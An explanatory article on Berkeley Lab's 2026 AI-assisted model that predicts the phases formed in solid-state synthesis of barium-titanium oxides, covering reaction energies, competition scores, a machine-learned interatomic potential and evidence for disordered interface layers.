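# Berkeley Lab's AI-assisted model of how solid materials form

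## What Berkeley Lab announced and why solids are hard to make

On 3 August 2026, the US Department of Energy's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) announced a computer model of solid-state synthesis, a common way to make ceramics, battery cathodes and many other inorganic solids by mixing powders and heating them, usually without melting the whole batch. Given a recipe, the model simulates which compounds form as the powders heat up, including temporary ones that later disappear and unwanted ones that stay in the product. Berkeley Lab calls it the first predictive model to account for how atoms travel during these reactions, and says a simulation takes minutes. So far the researchers have trained and tested it on one family of materials, the barium-titanium oxides, and found that its results agree strongly with published experiments.

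Vir Karan, Max Gallant, Yuxing Fei, Gerbrand Ceder and Kristin Persson, all of Berkeley Lab and the University of California, Berkeley, developed the model. *Nature Materials* received their study, *Ion correlations explain kinetic selectivity in diffusion-limited solid-state synthesis reactions*, on 14 January 2025 and accepted it on 30 March 2026. Market Business News gives the publication date as 28 April 2026. A preprint with the same title is dated 17 January 2025, so the method was about a year and a half old when Berkeley Lab announced it.

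A user supplies a recipe consisting of the starting powders (precursors), the ratio in which to mix them, the gas around them, and a heating schedule that gives the temperature and length of each stage. *ReactCA* (Gallant, McDermott and colleagues, 2024) introduced the oldest part of the model, which simulates the powder batch. In that version, the gas had to be a single element such as oxygen, nitrogen or argon. This ruled out carbon dioxide, which matters for the example below.

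The simulation produces a curve for each phase (a solid with its own composition and crystal structure), showing how much of it the batch contains as heating proceeds. For equal amounts of barium oxide and titanium dioxide, for example, the curve for Ba2TiO4 rises early and then falls, and BaTiO3 makes up nearly the whole batch by the end. The study plots these curves against progress through the simulation, in arbitrary units, alongside the temperature. They show the order and temperatures in which phases appear and disappear, but not how many hours to run the furnace.

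### Making barium titanate

BaTiO3, barium titanate, is a ferroelectric: it has a built-in electric polarisation that a voltage can reverse. Manufacturers use it in multilayer ceramic capacitors, piezoelectric transducers and electro-optic devices. The conventional recipe starts from barium carbonate and titanium dioxide:

BaCO3 + TiO2 → BaTiO3 + CO2

Karan and colleagues give 1,000 to 1,300°C as the usual temperature range. *Solid-State Synthesis for High-Tetragonality, Small-Particle Barium Titanate* describes one traditional version, which uses three hours of heating at 1,050°C in air. As the temperature rises, the carbonate gives off its carbon dioxide at about 1,100 K (roughly 830°C) and leaves barium oxide, BaO. The researchers assume this happens before barium and titanium start to combine, so their simulations begin with BaO. In a real furnace, carbon dioxide in the surrounding gas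 can cause problems by making BaCO3 more stable relative to BaTiO3. *Structures and Role of the Intermediate Phases on the Crystallization of BaTiO3* describes this problem as common to solid-state and water-based methods.

The equation describes the batch as a whole, which has one barium for every titanium, exactly the ratio in BaTiO3. But each grain of powder touches only its neighbors, and most contacts are between two grains. *Assessing Thermodynamic Selectivity of Solid-State Reactions for the Predictive Synthesis* (McDermott, McBride and colleagues, 2023) points out that a random packing has very few spots where three or more grains meet. Where a grain of BaO touches a grain of TiO2, what forms depends on which ions are available there, and little on the overall ratio.

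In practice the first new phase is generally Ba2TiO4, which takes two units of BaO for each TiO2. It now sits between the two original grains and touches both, so there are two new contacts where there used to be one. On the titanium side it can react again:

Ba2TiO4 + TiO2 → 2 BaTiO3

If that reaction goes to completion, Ba2TiO4 is an intermediate, a phase that forms during heating and is gone by the end, but any that remains is an impurity. The same is true of BaTi2O5, which has two titanium atoms for each barium atom and tends to form at higher temperatures. Each new phase can touch other phases and react with them, and McDermott and colleagues count at least 12 compounds of barium, titanium and oxygen that chemists have observed. When McDermott's team heated BaCO3 and TiO2 for an hour, the reaction was largely incomplete even at 1,000°C, and a good deal of BaTi2O5 had formed.

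### Why a recipe can take years to find

The usual remedies are to heat for longer, or to take the powder out, grind it again so that fresh surfaces meet, and put it back. Heating time and grinding are two of the six choices that McDermott and colleagues list for a recipe, along with the precursors, the temperature, the gas and the way the batch cools. Four options for each would make 4,096 recipes, and every trial requires a furnace run followed by X-ray measurements to identify the product.

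Chemists use experience and rules of thumb to narrow the options. The best known is Tammann's rule, under which a reaction starts at about two thirds of the melting temperature of the precursor that melts first. Other habits have less justification, such as heating for four or eight hours because those times are customary. McDermott and colleagues cite earlier work in which, in the worst cases, protocols that people chose this way succeeded less often than random ones.

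Even a familiar recipe can give different results in different furnaces. Alkathy, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *Furnace-Dependent Phase Evolution of Ball-Milled BaTiO3 Powders under Nominally Identical Calcination Conditions*, divided one batch of BaCO3 and TiO2 into three portions and heated each in a different furnace set to the same programme, eight hours at 1,200°C. Two portions came out as pure BaTiO3, within the detection limit of their X-ray instrument. The third had a trace of a second phase, most probably BaTi2O5. When they put thermocouples inside, they found that the powder in that furnace had reached only about 1,028°C; without that measurement, a chemist might well have blamed the recipe for the second phase.

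This is for one of the most heavily studied ceramics. For a compound that nobody has made before, Berkeley Lab estimates that finding a working recipe takes anywhere from weeks to years. Software can now propose new materials much faster than that, so a simulation that could rule out bad recipes in advance would be useful.

### Driving force and kinetics

What a heated powder turns into depends on both driving force and kinetics. The driving force is the free energy that a reaction releases, given here per atom. Free energy is energy corrected for entropy, and at fixed temperature and pressure a reaction can only run by itself in the direction that lowers it. Kinetics is how fast the reaction goes. A reaction with a large driving force can still be so slow that the mixture sits unchanged at room temperature indefinitely.

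McDermott and colleagues calculate that BaO and TiO2 release about 0.24 electronvolts per atom when they form BaTiO3 at 800°C (the electronvolt is the usual unit of energy for single atoms). But if one part of the batch first turns into Ba2TiO4 and another into BaTi2O5, most of that energy is released in forming these impurities. The two compounds together contain barium and titanium in the right proportion to make BaTiO3, but they calculate that this last step releases only about 0.001 electronvolts per atom at 600°C. When they used the two impurities as starting powders, the reaction gave a very pure product but was very slow. The two quantities are therefore not fully independent, since a small driving force also tends to slow the reaction.

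Kinetics matters in any reaction, but ingredients come into contact much more easily in a liquid, where molecules move around and a chemist can stir. Gallant and colleagues note that simulations of liquid reactions commonly let every particle meet every other regardless of position. That shortcut fails for powders, because a grain reacts only with what it touches. Once a layer of product has formed, it separates the two precursors, and ions (charged atoms, here Ba2+, Ti4+ and O2-) must cross it for growth to continue. The repeating unit of the BaTiO3 crystal is about 0.4 nanometres wide, so a layer one micrometre thick is about 2,500 units deep. Growth slows as the layer thickens.

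The main reason for the high temperatures is that heat speeds up the ions, but it does not speed up all of them equally in all phases. If one possible product has a far larger driving force than the others, the differences in speed may not matter much. If several are close in energy, the product whose ions cross the layer fastest has the advantage, even when it is not the most stable. Persson's team chose the barium-titanium oxides because they expected the possible products to be close enough in energy for ion speed to matter.

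### What the model computes with, and where the AI is

The energies come from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method for computing the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them. DFT needs no experimental data on the compound, but it takes a lot of computing time, which rises steeply with the number of atoms.

The Materials Project, an open-access database that Berkeley Lab manages, already holds the results of those calculations for a very large number of crystals, so researchers don't have to repeat them for every recipe. Its associate director, Anubhav Jain, recalled in an interview with Berkeley Lab (2026) that when the project began, many people thought such simulations were impossible to automate because choosing the settings took too much physical insight. The energies that the model takes from the database are for perfectly ordered crystals at absolute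 zero, conditions that differ from those inside a furnace.

Molecular dynamics simulates how atoms move by calculating the force on every atom, moving them all forward by a tiny time step, and repeating. Each step here is one femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. With DFT forces, the researchers' main runs covered 20 picoseconds (20,000 steps). To measure how ions drift, they needed a steady stretch of at least 200 picoseconds.

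A machine-learned interatomic potential is a model trained on DFT results to predict energies and forces for new arrangements of the same elements, using a small fraction of the computation DFT needs. By using one in place of DFT, Karan and colleagues could run each simulation for five nanoseconds, or five million steps.

This potential is the main AI component of the work. The team also used two smaller ones from other groups. One estimates how atomic vibrations change a compound's free energy at high temperature, which corrects for part of the difference from absolute zero. The other is a neural network that estimates melting points, which the model needs to apply Tammann's rule. The rest is conventional physics and a simulation that picks reactions at random according to a formula the researchers wrote themselves.

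The Berkeley Lab model takes a recipe from a chemist and predicts what it would probably produce. It contains no language model, unlike MatterChat, a separate Berkeley Lab system that connects a large language model to a model of the forces between atoms and is the subject of *New MatterChat Model Helps AI to ‘See’ the Language of Science*. The new model also doesn't suggest recipes, as DiffSyn does, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained on more than 23,000 published recipes. Technology Networks reports in *AI Model Guides Scientists Through the Synthesis of Complex Materials* that a chemist enters a desired structure and DiffSyn suggests temperatures, times and precursor ratios for making it. Someone could run the Berkeley model on a long list of candidate recipes and keep the best, and Karan and colleagues expect it to be useful in that way.

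The calculation has four stages. Energies from the Materials Project, corrected for temperature, give the driving force of every possible reaction. Molecular dynamics with the learned potential shows how ions move through the disordered, liquid-like layer that the researchers assume lies between two reacting grains. A formula converts that motion into a rate for each phase that might form. Finally, a three-dimensional grid of simulated grains reacts in small steps until the heating schedule ends, with faster and more favourable reactions occurring more often.

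## Predicting products from energies alone

Earlier methods predicted products from energies alone because energies are easy to look up and ion speeds are hard to calculate. These methods work better than one might expect. The new model still uses the same energies, so any errors in them carry over to its predictions.

### Reading a convex hull

A convex hull is the lower boundary of a plot of energy against composition. For BaO and TiO2, the horizontal axis runs from pure BaO to pure TiO2, and the vertical axis gives the change in free energy per atom when the two react. The unreacted powders sit at zero at either end, and every product is a point below zero. A string stretched tight underneath all the points would trace the hull. Phases on the hull are stable, while a phase above it can release energy by splitting into the stable phases on either side.

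Karan and colleagues consider nine products, listed here from most barium to most titanium: Ba3TiO5, Ba2TiO4, BaTiO3, BaTi2O5, Ba6Ti17O40, Ba4Ti13O30, BaTi4O9, Ba2Ti9O20 and BaTi5O11. Chemists have seen all except Ba3TiO5 form in solid-state reactions. Ba2TiO4 is the lowest point on the plot, which means it has the largest driving force.

A 1:1 mixture of BaO and TiO2 ends up as BaTiO3 because this releases more energy overall than forming Ba2TiO4, even though Ba2TiO4 releases more per atom. The calculations of McDermott and colleagues imply that, at 800°C, forming BaTiO3 releases 239 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom and forming Ba2TiO4 about 300. Two units of BaO and two of TiO2 contain ten atoms, so turning them all into BaTiO3 releases 2,390 meV. Forming Ba2TiO4 instead uses up the barium after seven atoms have reacted, which releases about 2,100 meV and leaves one unit of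 TiO2 over.

Where two grains touch, though, each has plenty of material behind the contact, so the product that releases the most energy per atom can form first. The overall ratio of the powders starts to matter only later, as one of them runs short.

*Quantifying the regime of thermodynamic control for solid-state reactions* (Szymanski, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly with lithium hydroxide and niobium oxide. The researchers mixed the powders at lithium-to-niobium ratios of 1:1, 1:4 and 4:1 and took X-ray measurements during heating. Li3NbO4, the product with the largest driving force, formed first at all three ratios. The ratio affected only what the powder turned into afterwards.

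### Correcting for heat

The Materials Project energies are for absolute zero, where entropy contributes nothing to the free energy. In a furnace, atomic vibrations lower a solid's free energy substantially, and by different amounts in different crystals. Calculating the vibrations of every crystal would take far too long, so the researchers estimate the correction with a formula that Bartel and colleagues published in 2018. The formula, which was derived by machine learning from data on known compounds, uses the temperature and simple properties of the crystal, such as its volume per atom and the masses of its atoms.

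When only solids are involved, much of the correction cancels out. Between 800 and 1,300°C, the energy that BaO and TiO2 release in forming BaTiO3 falls only from 239 to 225 meV per atom. Gases have much more entropy, so the energy of a reaction that gives off gas depends far more on temperature. By the same method, the usual reaction of BaCO3 with TiO2 would absorb 42 meV per atom at 600°C but release 28 at 1,100°C. McDermott's team suspects that the 600°C figure is partly due to an error in the energy of BaCO3.

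The calculated temperatures are approximate. In the doctoral thesis *Modeling Reaction Pathways in the Solid-State Synthesis of Inorganic Materials*, McDermott (2023) calculated that the yttrium-manganese oxide Y2Mn2O7 is stable up to about 1,100°C, but in experiments YMnO3 already forms in its place at 950°C.

Real crystals can also have missing atoms or a composition that varies over a range, unlike most of those in the database, and no heat correction can fix this mismatch. In an example from the thesis, chemists reacted NaMnO2 with YOCl in oxygen and got some Y2Mn2O7 mixed with two unwanted oxides. When they started from Na0.7MnO2, a similar material with 30% of the sodium missing, Y2Mn2O7 was the only yttrium-manganese oxide to form, although the reaction was still incomplete after 24 hours. A hull containing only NaMnO2, and not its sodium-deficient form, would not show that difference.

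### Reaction networks and competition scores

A hull for two powders covers only one contact, but a synthesis can involve many reactions in a row. In 2021 McDermott, Dwaraknath and Persson introduced reaction networks to deal with this. A reaction network is a very large map in which each link is a possible reaction, with a weight that depends on its energy. Route-finding software then looks for the paths from the precursors to the target with the lowest total weight. McDermott compared these paths with published experiments on four materials. The network included important intermediates, and for several of the four it reproduced the observed pathway. Karan's team uses the same approach to list the possible reactions for ReactCA, its grid simulation.

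McDermott and colleagues defined two scores for assessing how many impurities will form along a path to the target, since finding the path doesn't show this. Both scores should be as low as possible.

Primary competition, C1, compares the target with its strongest rival when the two precursors first react:

C1 = (energy released by the best competing reaction) − (energy released by the target reaction)

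For BaTiO3 from BaO and TiO2 at 800°C, the score is 300 − 239 = 61 meV per atom. A positive score means something else is likely to form first.

Secondary competition, C2, concerns the reactions that may follow once the target has formed. A layer of BaTiO3, for example, touches BaO on one side and TiO2 on the other, and it may react with either. C2 adds up the energy that such reactions would release until none are left. The total depends on the order of the reactions, which is not known in advance, so the score averages over all possible orders. With three competing phases on one side of the target, there are five possible orders.

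The team applied the scores to 3,520 reactions that software had extracted from published papers. If these recipes worked, the reactions should all release energy, and 82.8% of them did in the calculations. Most of the exceptions involved oxygen, carbon dioxide or water vapour, whose pressure in the furnace is hard to know. About 17% of the reactions had no competitor at the first step, and 23% had almost no secondary competition. Some of the recipes with very poor competition scores were data errors, such as those that listed metallic bismuth when the original chemists had apparently used none.

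BaTiO3 came out as a difficult target, and no published recipe for it scored well. The worst recipe started from BaO. BaO releases far more energy than BaCO3, but the recipe scored poorly because the competing reactions also release more. The ranking depends on the weight given to each score. McDermott's team gave 45% to each competition score and 10% to the driving force, and called the choice arbitrary.

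### Testing the scores on nine recipes

To test whether the scores predict anything, McDermott and colleagues calculated 82,985 possible reactions that make BaTiO3 and picked nine to try. They deliberately chose a wide spread, including two they expected to fail. Each sample went into a furnace that was hotter at one end, so one run covered a range of temperatures, from roughly 200 to 1,000°C across the experiments. After the sample cooled, they took X-ray measurements along its length to find which phases had formed at each temperature. The runs were short, typically a little over an hour, to catch intermediates before they vanished.

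The energies and scores in the table are calculated for 600°C, in meV per atom. A negative number in the second column means the reaction would absorb energy.

| Precursors | Energy released | C1 | C2 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaCO3 + TiO2 | −42 | 43 | 0 | Largely incomplete, much BaTi2O5 |
| BaO2 + TiO2 | 180 | 21 | 119 | Started at a lower temperature, many impurities, then stalled |
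| Ba2TiO4 + TiO2 | 36 | 30 | 43 | Very few impurities, slow |
| Ba2TiO4 + BaTi2O5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | Very few impurities, slow |
| Ba(OH)2·H2O + Ti | 530 | 70 | 534 | BaTiO3 at 400–500°C, then mostly impurities |
| BaCl2 + Na2TiO3 | 75 | −7 | 40 | Mostly BaTiO3 and salt by 600–700°C |
| BaS + Na2TiO3 | 48 | −1 | 41 | Mostly BaTiO3 and Na2S by 600–700°C |
| BaS + TiO2 | −90 | 90 | 0 | Largely unreacted |
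| BaSO4 + TiO2 | −178 | 178 | 0 | Largely unreacted |

The scores predicted the outcomes fairly well. Recipes with a larger driving force tended to leave less precursor behind, those with a lower C1 tended to make more of the target, and those with a higher C2 tended to make more impurities. These trends are rough, as expected from nine very different reactions. The method also identified the two unconventional recipes that use Na2TiO3, both of which made BaTiO3 faster and with fewer impurities than the usual route.

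The failures were mostly reactions that ran too slowly. The BaO2 recipe stalled despite a strong driving force, probably because its maximum temperature of 750 to 800°C was too low for the ions to move fast enough. The two recipes that start from Ba2TiO4 were clean but slow. McDermott's team names the reliance on energies alone as the method's main limitation.

McDermott's team had chosen BaTiO3 partly because barium-titanium oxides form easily, which suggested that kinetics would not distort the results much. Karan's team, which shares three authors with McDermott's, later chose the same oxides because it expected kinetics to matter. Both could be right, because energies can explain why a given impurity appears, since it may be the most favourable product at a particular contact, but that doesn't explain how much of it builds up or how long it lasts.

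### When energy is enough

Szymanski and colleagues investigated how large an energy advantage must be to determine which product forms first. They tested 37 pairs of precursors, each containing a transition metal and either lithium or sodium. For 11 pairs, they used intense X-rays from a synchrotron to scan the powder once or twice a minute as it heated. For the other 26, they used a laboratory instrument with a machine-learning program that directed each scan to the most informative parts of the X-ray pattern.

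In the lithium-niobium system, with lithium hydroxide as the lithium source, Li3NbO4 has the largest driving force at 127 meV per atom, followed by LiNbO3 at 62, and Li3NbO4 formed first. With lithium carbonate, the driving force is 35 meV per atom for Li3NbO4 and 30 for LiNbO3, but LiNbO3 formed first.

In 14 pairs, the product that would release the most energy exceeded the next by at least about 60 meV per atom, and in all 14 it formed first. When the gap was smaller, other products often formed first, and did so more often as the gap approached zero. The gap predicted the first product better than the total energy released did. For example, when sodium nitrate reacted with TiO2, the most energetically favorable product would have released 241 meV per atom, but the one that formed first releases 220.

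The rule was correct in all 14 cases, but the sample is small. A rule that failed one time in ten would still get all 14 right more than a fifth of the time, and the team chose the threshold using the same data. None of the pairs contained barium, and Szymanski's team expects the threshold to vary with the elements involved. The researchers also calculated the gap for 699,189 pairs of compounds in the Materials Project, and only about 15% had a gap above 60 meV. For the other 85%, energy alone may not reliably predict even the first product.

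### Where the barium-titanium oxides fall

Karan and colleagues use this threshold to argue that the barium-titanium oxides need a model that includes kinetics. They give the gap between Ba2TiO4 and BaTiO3 as about 51 meV per atom, and the gap for BaTi2O5 as 46.

The second number can't be the distance from Ba2TiO4, although they describe it that way. BaTiO3 lies between the other two in composition, so if BaTi2O5 were only 46 meV behind Ba2TiO4, a straight line between those two would pass well below BaTiO3, and BaTiO3 would be unstable. More likely, 46 meV is the additional gap from BaTiO3 to BaTi2O5, which would put BaTi2O5 about 97 meV behind Ba2TiO4. That agrees with McDermott's value of 1 meV per atom for the reaction between Ba2TiO4 and BaTi2O5.

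This leaves a relevant gap of 51 meV, just under the threshold. McDermott and colleagues calculated the same gap as 61 meV at 800°C and 80 meV at 1,300°C, both above the threshold. The difference may come from the temperature or from the experimental data they used for some compounds. Because the threshold is approximate, a system this close to it could fall on either side.

The threshold also applies only to the first product, which the energies predict correctly, since Ba2TiO4 generally does form first. The later steps are a better argument for including kinetics. Turning Ba2TiO4 and TiO2 into BaTiO3 releases only 36 meV per atom at 600°C, and combining Ba2TiO4 with BaTi2O5 releases almost nothing. Szymanski and colleagues warn that later steps like these are less likely to follow energy alone. The hull shows that BaTiO3 should be the final product, but an impurity could easily remain when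 the heating ends.

### Is it the first model to include atomic transport?

Older models also account for how atoms travel, so Berkeley Lab's claim to have the first predictive model that does so is true only if the older ones don't count as predictive.

Chemists have long used rate equations for solid-state reactions, including some that assume diffusion through a growing layer of product. They heat a mixture, measure how much has reacted at different times, and adjust a rate constant until the equation fits the measurements. The constant summarises that experiment, but as Karan and colleagues point out, this method can't predict the products of a reaction that nobody has run.

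Phase-field modelling is a more ambitious approach that describes a material through quantities that vary smoothly from place to place, such as the concentration of each element, and solves linked differential equations to follow how these change. The calculation includes diffusion and the shapes of the grains. But the modeller has to supply diffusion and nucleation data from experiments or other models, so the method suits materials that are already well understood. According to Karan's team, earlier studies also kept to simpler cases, such as single-step reactions with no intermediates, or phases chosen in advance growing from a melt.

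The Berkeley model calculates ion movement from simulated atoms and lets nine possible products compete, so the claim is fair if read narrowly. However, the researchers adjusted one scaling factor, partly to make reactions start above the temperature at which BaCO3 breaks down. In the journal article, they describe the work as an advance in prediction but don't call it a first.

*Observing and modeling the sequential pairwise reactions that drive solid-state ceramic synthesis* (2020), a study of the superconductor YBa2Cu3O6+x, called for a framework that would add nucleation, diffusion and crystal growth to the energies of reactions between pairs of phases. Until then, it recommended using instruments to observe reactions as they happen. The Berkeley model adds diffusion and diffusion-limited growth but does not simulate nucleation.

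## Simulating atoms in the disordered layer between two powders

To include kinetics, the model must account for how fast ions move from one grain to the other, which depends on what lies between the grains. Karan and colleagues assume that a disordered layer lies there, in which atoms move much as they do in a liquid. They propose that a new crystal grows as fast as its ions can cross a layer of the same composition. For BaTiO3, for example, they simulate a disordered mass of barium, titanium and oxygen in the ratio 1:1:3 and measure how the ions travel through it. They do the same for the other eight possible products.

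Berkeley Lab describes the disorder as the researchers' hypothesis, and Persson compares the atoms to crowds leaving an arena after a concert. The idea is physically reasonable, because atoms at the boundary between two crystals don't fit properly into either and can come loose well below the melting point of both. Mixing two solids can also lower the melting point, as salt does on an icy road. However, according to Lotnyk's doctoral thesis, *Solid state reactions in electroceramic systems* (2007), the lowest melting point of any mixture of BaTiO3 and TiO2 is 1,332°C (about 1,605 K). Much of the heating in the simulated recipes is below that temperature. On the titanium-rich side, at least, an ordinary melt would freeze, so "liquid-like" must mean a disordered solid or a very thin film.

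### What the uniform layer leaves out

A real layer between BaO and TiO2 would be thin, with more barium near the BaO and more titanium near the TiO2. The crystals on either side would restrict how its atoms move. The simulated material has the same composition throughout and repeats endlessly in every direction, so its ions never reach a crystal.

The model's rate formula also simplifies by treating the whole product layer as disordered, however thick it grows. In a real grain, most of that layer would already have crystallised. Ions usually move much more slowly through a crystal, where they have to wait for a vacant site or travel along the boundaries between crystals, so the simulated speeds are probably too high. This is acceptable to some extent because a scaling factor shared by all reactions sets the overall pace. But the model still relies on the phases having roughly the same order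 of ion speed in the disordered material as in a real product layer, and I know of no obvious reason why they must.

The uniform boxes have advantages. In a perfect crystal, a barium ion would hardly ever leave its site during a simulation of a few nanoseconds, so there would be little motion to measure. A disordered box needs only about 100 atoms, and the results from nine boxes can be used for any mixture of BaO and TiO2.

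### Building the potential

To produce training examples for the learned potential, the team ran short DFT simulations of disordered material. A program packed atoms at random into a box in the right proportions. The density of a random packing is usually wrong, so the researchers scaled the box to 0.8 and 1.2 times its original volume, ran DFT molecular dynamics for four picoseconds at each size, and estimated the volume at which the material would settle. They adjusted this volume until the energy converged, then started the main run of 20 picoseconds.

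Karan and colleagues did this for BaTiO3, Ba2TiO4, BaTi2O5 and BaTi5O11 at 1,000, 1,250 and 1,500 K, and trained the potential on 75 trajectories in all. They saved a snapshot every 100 femtoseconds, which gives 200 from each main run. DFT gives the total energy of each snapshot and the force on every atom in it. They added data on barium-titanium-oxygen crystals from the Materials Project.

The potential is an atomic cluster expansion, a method that Ralf Drautz published in 2019. It splits the energy of the box into one contribution per atom:

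E = E1 + E2 + … + EN

Each contribution depends only on the neighbors within 5 ångströms (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, and a titanium-oxygen bond is about two ångströms long). The simplest terms use the distance to one neighbor. Others use two neighbors, so they also depend on the angle between them, and the rest use larger clusters. None of the terms changes if the whole arrangement rotates or two identical atoms swap places, because the true energy wouldn't change either.

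The researchers used 500 of these functions for each element. Training finds the weights that best reproduce the DFT results, which is closer to a very large curve fit than to training a neural network. The force on an atom follows from how the energy changes as the atom moves. Force errors made up 99% of the training penalty at first and 90% in a second stage. The simulations depend on forces, and a snapshot of 100 atoms provides 300 force components to learn from but only one energy.

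### Active learning

A fitted potential predicts forces for any arrangement of atoms, but its predictions may be badly wrong for arrangements unlike anything in its training data. In a long simulation these errors can compound, because a wrong force can push the atoms into an even stranger arrangement. The team reduced this risk with active learning, which uses simulations run with the potential itself to identify which examples to add to the training data next.

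In each round, the researchers simulated random packings of all nine products for up to 100 picoseconds at 2,000 K. These runs were hotter than any later ones, so the atoms reached more unusual arrangements. The software calculates an extrapolation grade, which measures how far an arrangement is from the training data. Any arrangement with a grade above 5 became a candidate for training, and a grade above 100 ended the run. From the candidates, they chose a varied subset, calculated its energies and forces with DFT, and trained the potential further. After four rounds, the training set held 4,628 structures containing 492,216 atoms.

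Five of the nine products had no DFT trajectories, so their disordered forms entered the training data only through active learning. Four of these five have compositions between those of the four that did have trajectories. The fifth, Ba3TiO5, has more barium than any of those four, so the potential is most likely to be wrong for it. An error there may not matter much, since Ba3TiO5 is the only product that chemists have not seen form in these reactions.

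### Why the runs must last nanoseconds

In a dense, disordered material, an ion spends most of its time rattling among its neighbors and only occasionally escapes, so a short simulation mostly records the rattling. Researchers can measure diffusion only once the average squared distance the ions have moved grows in proportion to time. Karan and colleagues simulated BaTiO3 at 750 K and could fit a straight line to all the curves of this quantity against time only after about 1.8 nanoseconds. DFT runs typically reach 10 to 50 picoseconds, which is far too short.

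In a chapter of *AI4X Roadmap* (Dale, Kazeev and colleagues, 2025), Bryant Li, Karan and Persson explain that the computation needed for DFT molecular dynamics rises with the cube of the number of atoms. They say the method is limited to 100 to 1,000 atoms and less than a nanosecond of simulated time.

The model also needs transport coefficients that link the motion of different ions, and these take even more data. Each barium ion gives a separate measurement of individual motion, but all the barium ions in a box give only one measurement of their combined motion. The team ran each five-nanosecond simulation from five starting arrangements, but still accepted uncertainties of up to 40% in the coefficients that link different kinds of ion, and 20% in the others. They left out the 750 K results because some phases gave no reliable fit.

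### How accurate the potential is

In the preprint's supplement, Karan and colleagues report root-mean-square errors of 16.5 meV per atom for energies and 239 meV per ångström for forces. They don't report errors separately for training structures and new ones, so the errors on new structures could be larger.

The supplement describes three other checks. For pairs of atoms in a vacuum, the potential gives strong repulsion at short range and roughly correct bond lengths for barium-oxygen and titanium-oxygen. When the researchers compressed and stretched known crystals by 30%, most of the energies matched DFT well. Even for the crystals with clear mismatches, the preferred volume and stiffness were within 5% of the DFT values. The researchers also compared the spacing of atoms in disordered BaTiO3 and Ba2TiO4 at 1,000 K with DFT simulations. The positions of the nearest neighbors matched almost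 exactly, but the results differed further out, especially beyond 5 ångströms.

The researchers attribute this partly to the 5-ångström cutoff and partly to the general lack of order at longer distances. The cutoff is a concern because electric forces between ions reach much further, although they largely cancel in a dense mixture of positive and negative ions. The chapter in Dale and colleagues lists poor treatment of charge and long-range forces among the main weaknesses of current learned potentials. These weaknesses could matter more here than in many other uses because the study's main finding is about how ions affect each other's motion.

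The model takes its driving forces from the Materials Project because the potential's energy error, 16.5 meV per atom, would be a serious problem when ranking phases by stability. Ba2TiO4 and BaTiO3 differ by only about 51 meV per atom. If their errors were independent, the typical error in the difference would be about 23 meV per atom, nearly half the gap. The reaction of Ba2TiO4 with BaTi2O5 to form BaTiO3 releases about 1 meV per atom, which is too little for the potential to resolve. Karan and colleagues warn that they did not design the potential for calculating crystal properties.

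Motion is less sensitive to this kind of error. If the potential overestimated the energy of every arrangement of one composition by 16.5 meV per atom, the forces would be unchanged and the ions would still move correctly. An ion's speed depends on the height of the energy barrier it crosses to get past its neighbors. For example, an error of 100 meV in that barrier would change the speed by a factor of about 2.5 at 1,250 K. The calculated difference between Ti-rich and Ba-rich phases is more than tenfold above 1,000 K, so it would probably remain despite such an error, but smaller differences among the Ti-rich phases might not.

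The checks in the supplement don't directly test how fast the ions move. Li, Karan and Persson write in their contribution to Dale and colleagues that simulations with learned potentials typically overestimate reaction rates. They cite a simulation of lithium metal touching a solid battery electrolyte, in which a protective layer formed faster than experiments suggest. This would matter for the Berkeley model mainly if the potential sped up some phases more than others.

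### A disordered layer between iron boride and boron

The Berkeley simulations start with disordered material, so they can't show whether such a layer would form between two crystals. Testing this requires simulating the crystals in contact. The lithium study did so with about 500,000 atoms for 10 nanoseconds, so the size of the calculation is no longer an obstacle in principle.

In *Interfacial melting as a thermodynamic indicator of solid-state synthesizability*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a crystal of iron boride, FeB, in contact with a crystal of boron. The simulation contained 1,440 atoms and ran at 1,500 K, well below the melting point of either material. After 800 picoseconds, both crystals were still ordered inside, but a disordered zone a few atomic layers thick had formed at each interface. Atoms that started at the interface kept drifting further from their original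 sites, as in a liquid, while those deeper inside stayed near theirs.

This is good evidence that a disordered layer can form without either solid melting. It is weaker evidence about barium titanate, because FeB and boron are not oxides and the forces between their atoms are quite different from those in an oxide. The layer's composition also varied from one side to the other, whereas each Berkeley simulation box had a uniform composition. Zhang's team made the same simplification in the rest of the study, where they treated each composition as a separate uniform melt. They acknowledge that this neglects the layer's thinness and changing composition.

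The team used these melts to investigate why chemists have made FeB4 at high pressure but not at low pressure. The calculated energies don't explain this, since at synthesis temperatures FeB4 is on the convex hull or within about 10 meV per atom of it even at ordinary pressure. Zhang and colleagues propose that the melt must also be stable. If G is the free energy of the melt and x is the fraction of boron, a uniform melt is unstable where

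d²G/dx² < 0

Here the free-energy curve bends downward, so a mixture of slightly more boron-rich and slightly more boron-poor regions has less free energy than the uniform melt. The melt therefore separates without an energy barrier, leaving no uniform liquid from which FeB4 could crystallise directly.

At 1,500 K and ordinary pressure, the calculated curve bends downward around the composition of FeB4, which means the melt is unstable there. The four iron borides that do form at ordinary pressure all have stable melts, including two that lie above the convex hull. At 10 gigapascals, about 100,000 atmospheres, the instability is much weaker, and at 1,800 K it is too small to distinguish from the uncertainty of the fit. The researchers also measured how strongly the composition fluctuates within the melt, and the results pointed to the same effect of pressure.

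The comparison with chromium suggests that this is a matter of degree. CrB4 has the same crystal structure as FeB4, and its melt is also slightly unstable at ordinary pressure. Chemists can still make it, although one reaction was incomplete after 192 hours at 1,523 K. An unstable melt therefore doesn't rule out a product. The team also accepts that a crystal might form by a route that avoids the melt.

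A similar problem could affect the Berkeley model, which calculates a rate for each product on the assumption that a uniform layer with that product's composition can exist. A box of about 100 atoms is too small to show separation over longer distances. Zhang's team has tested the idea only on mixtures of two elements and says complex oxides still need work.

### What microscopes show in barium titanate

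Lotnyk used an electron microscope to study the reaction between barium compounds and TiO2. He deposited films of BaCO3 about 50 nanometres thick on TiO2 crystals, heated them, and examined cross-sections in which individual rows of atoms were visible. In other experiments, he exposed hot TiO2 to BaO vapour.

One sample seems to fit the Berkeley hypothesis well. After one minute at 600°C in vacuum, the TiO2 had an amorphous film on it with a few small grains of BaTiO3. The film turned into crystalline BaTiO3 after a few minutes under the electron beam. But X-ray measurements had shown Ba2TiO4 forming under these conditions, and it was missing from the microscope sample. Ba2TiO4 breaks down in air, so the amorphous film may have been what was left of it.

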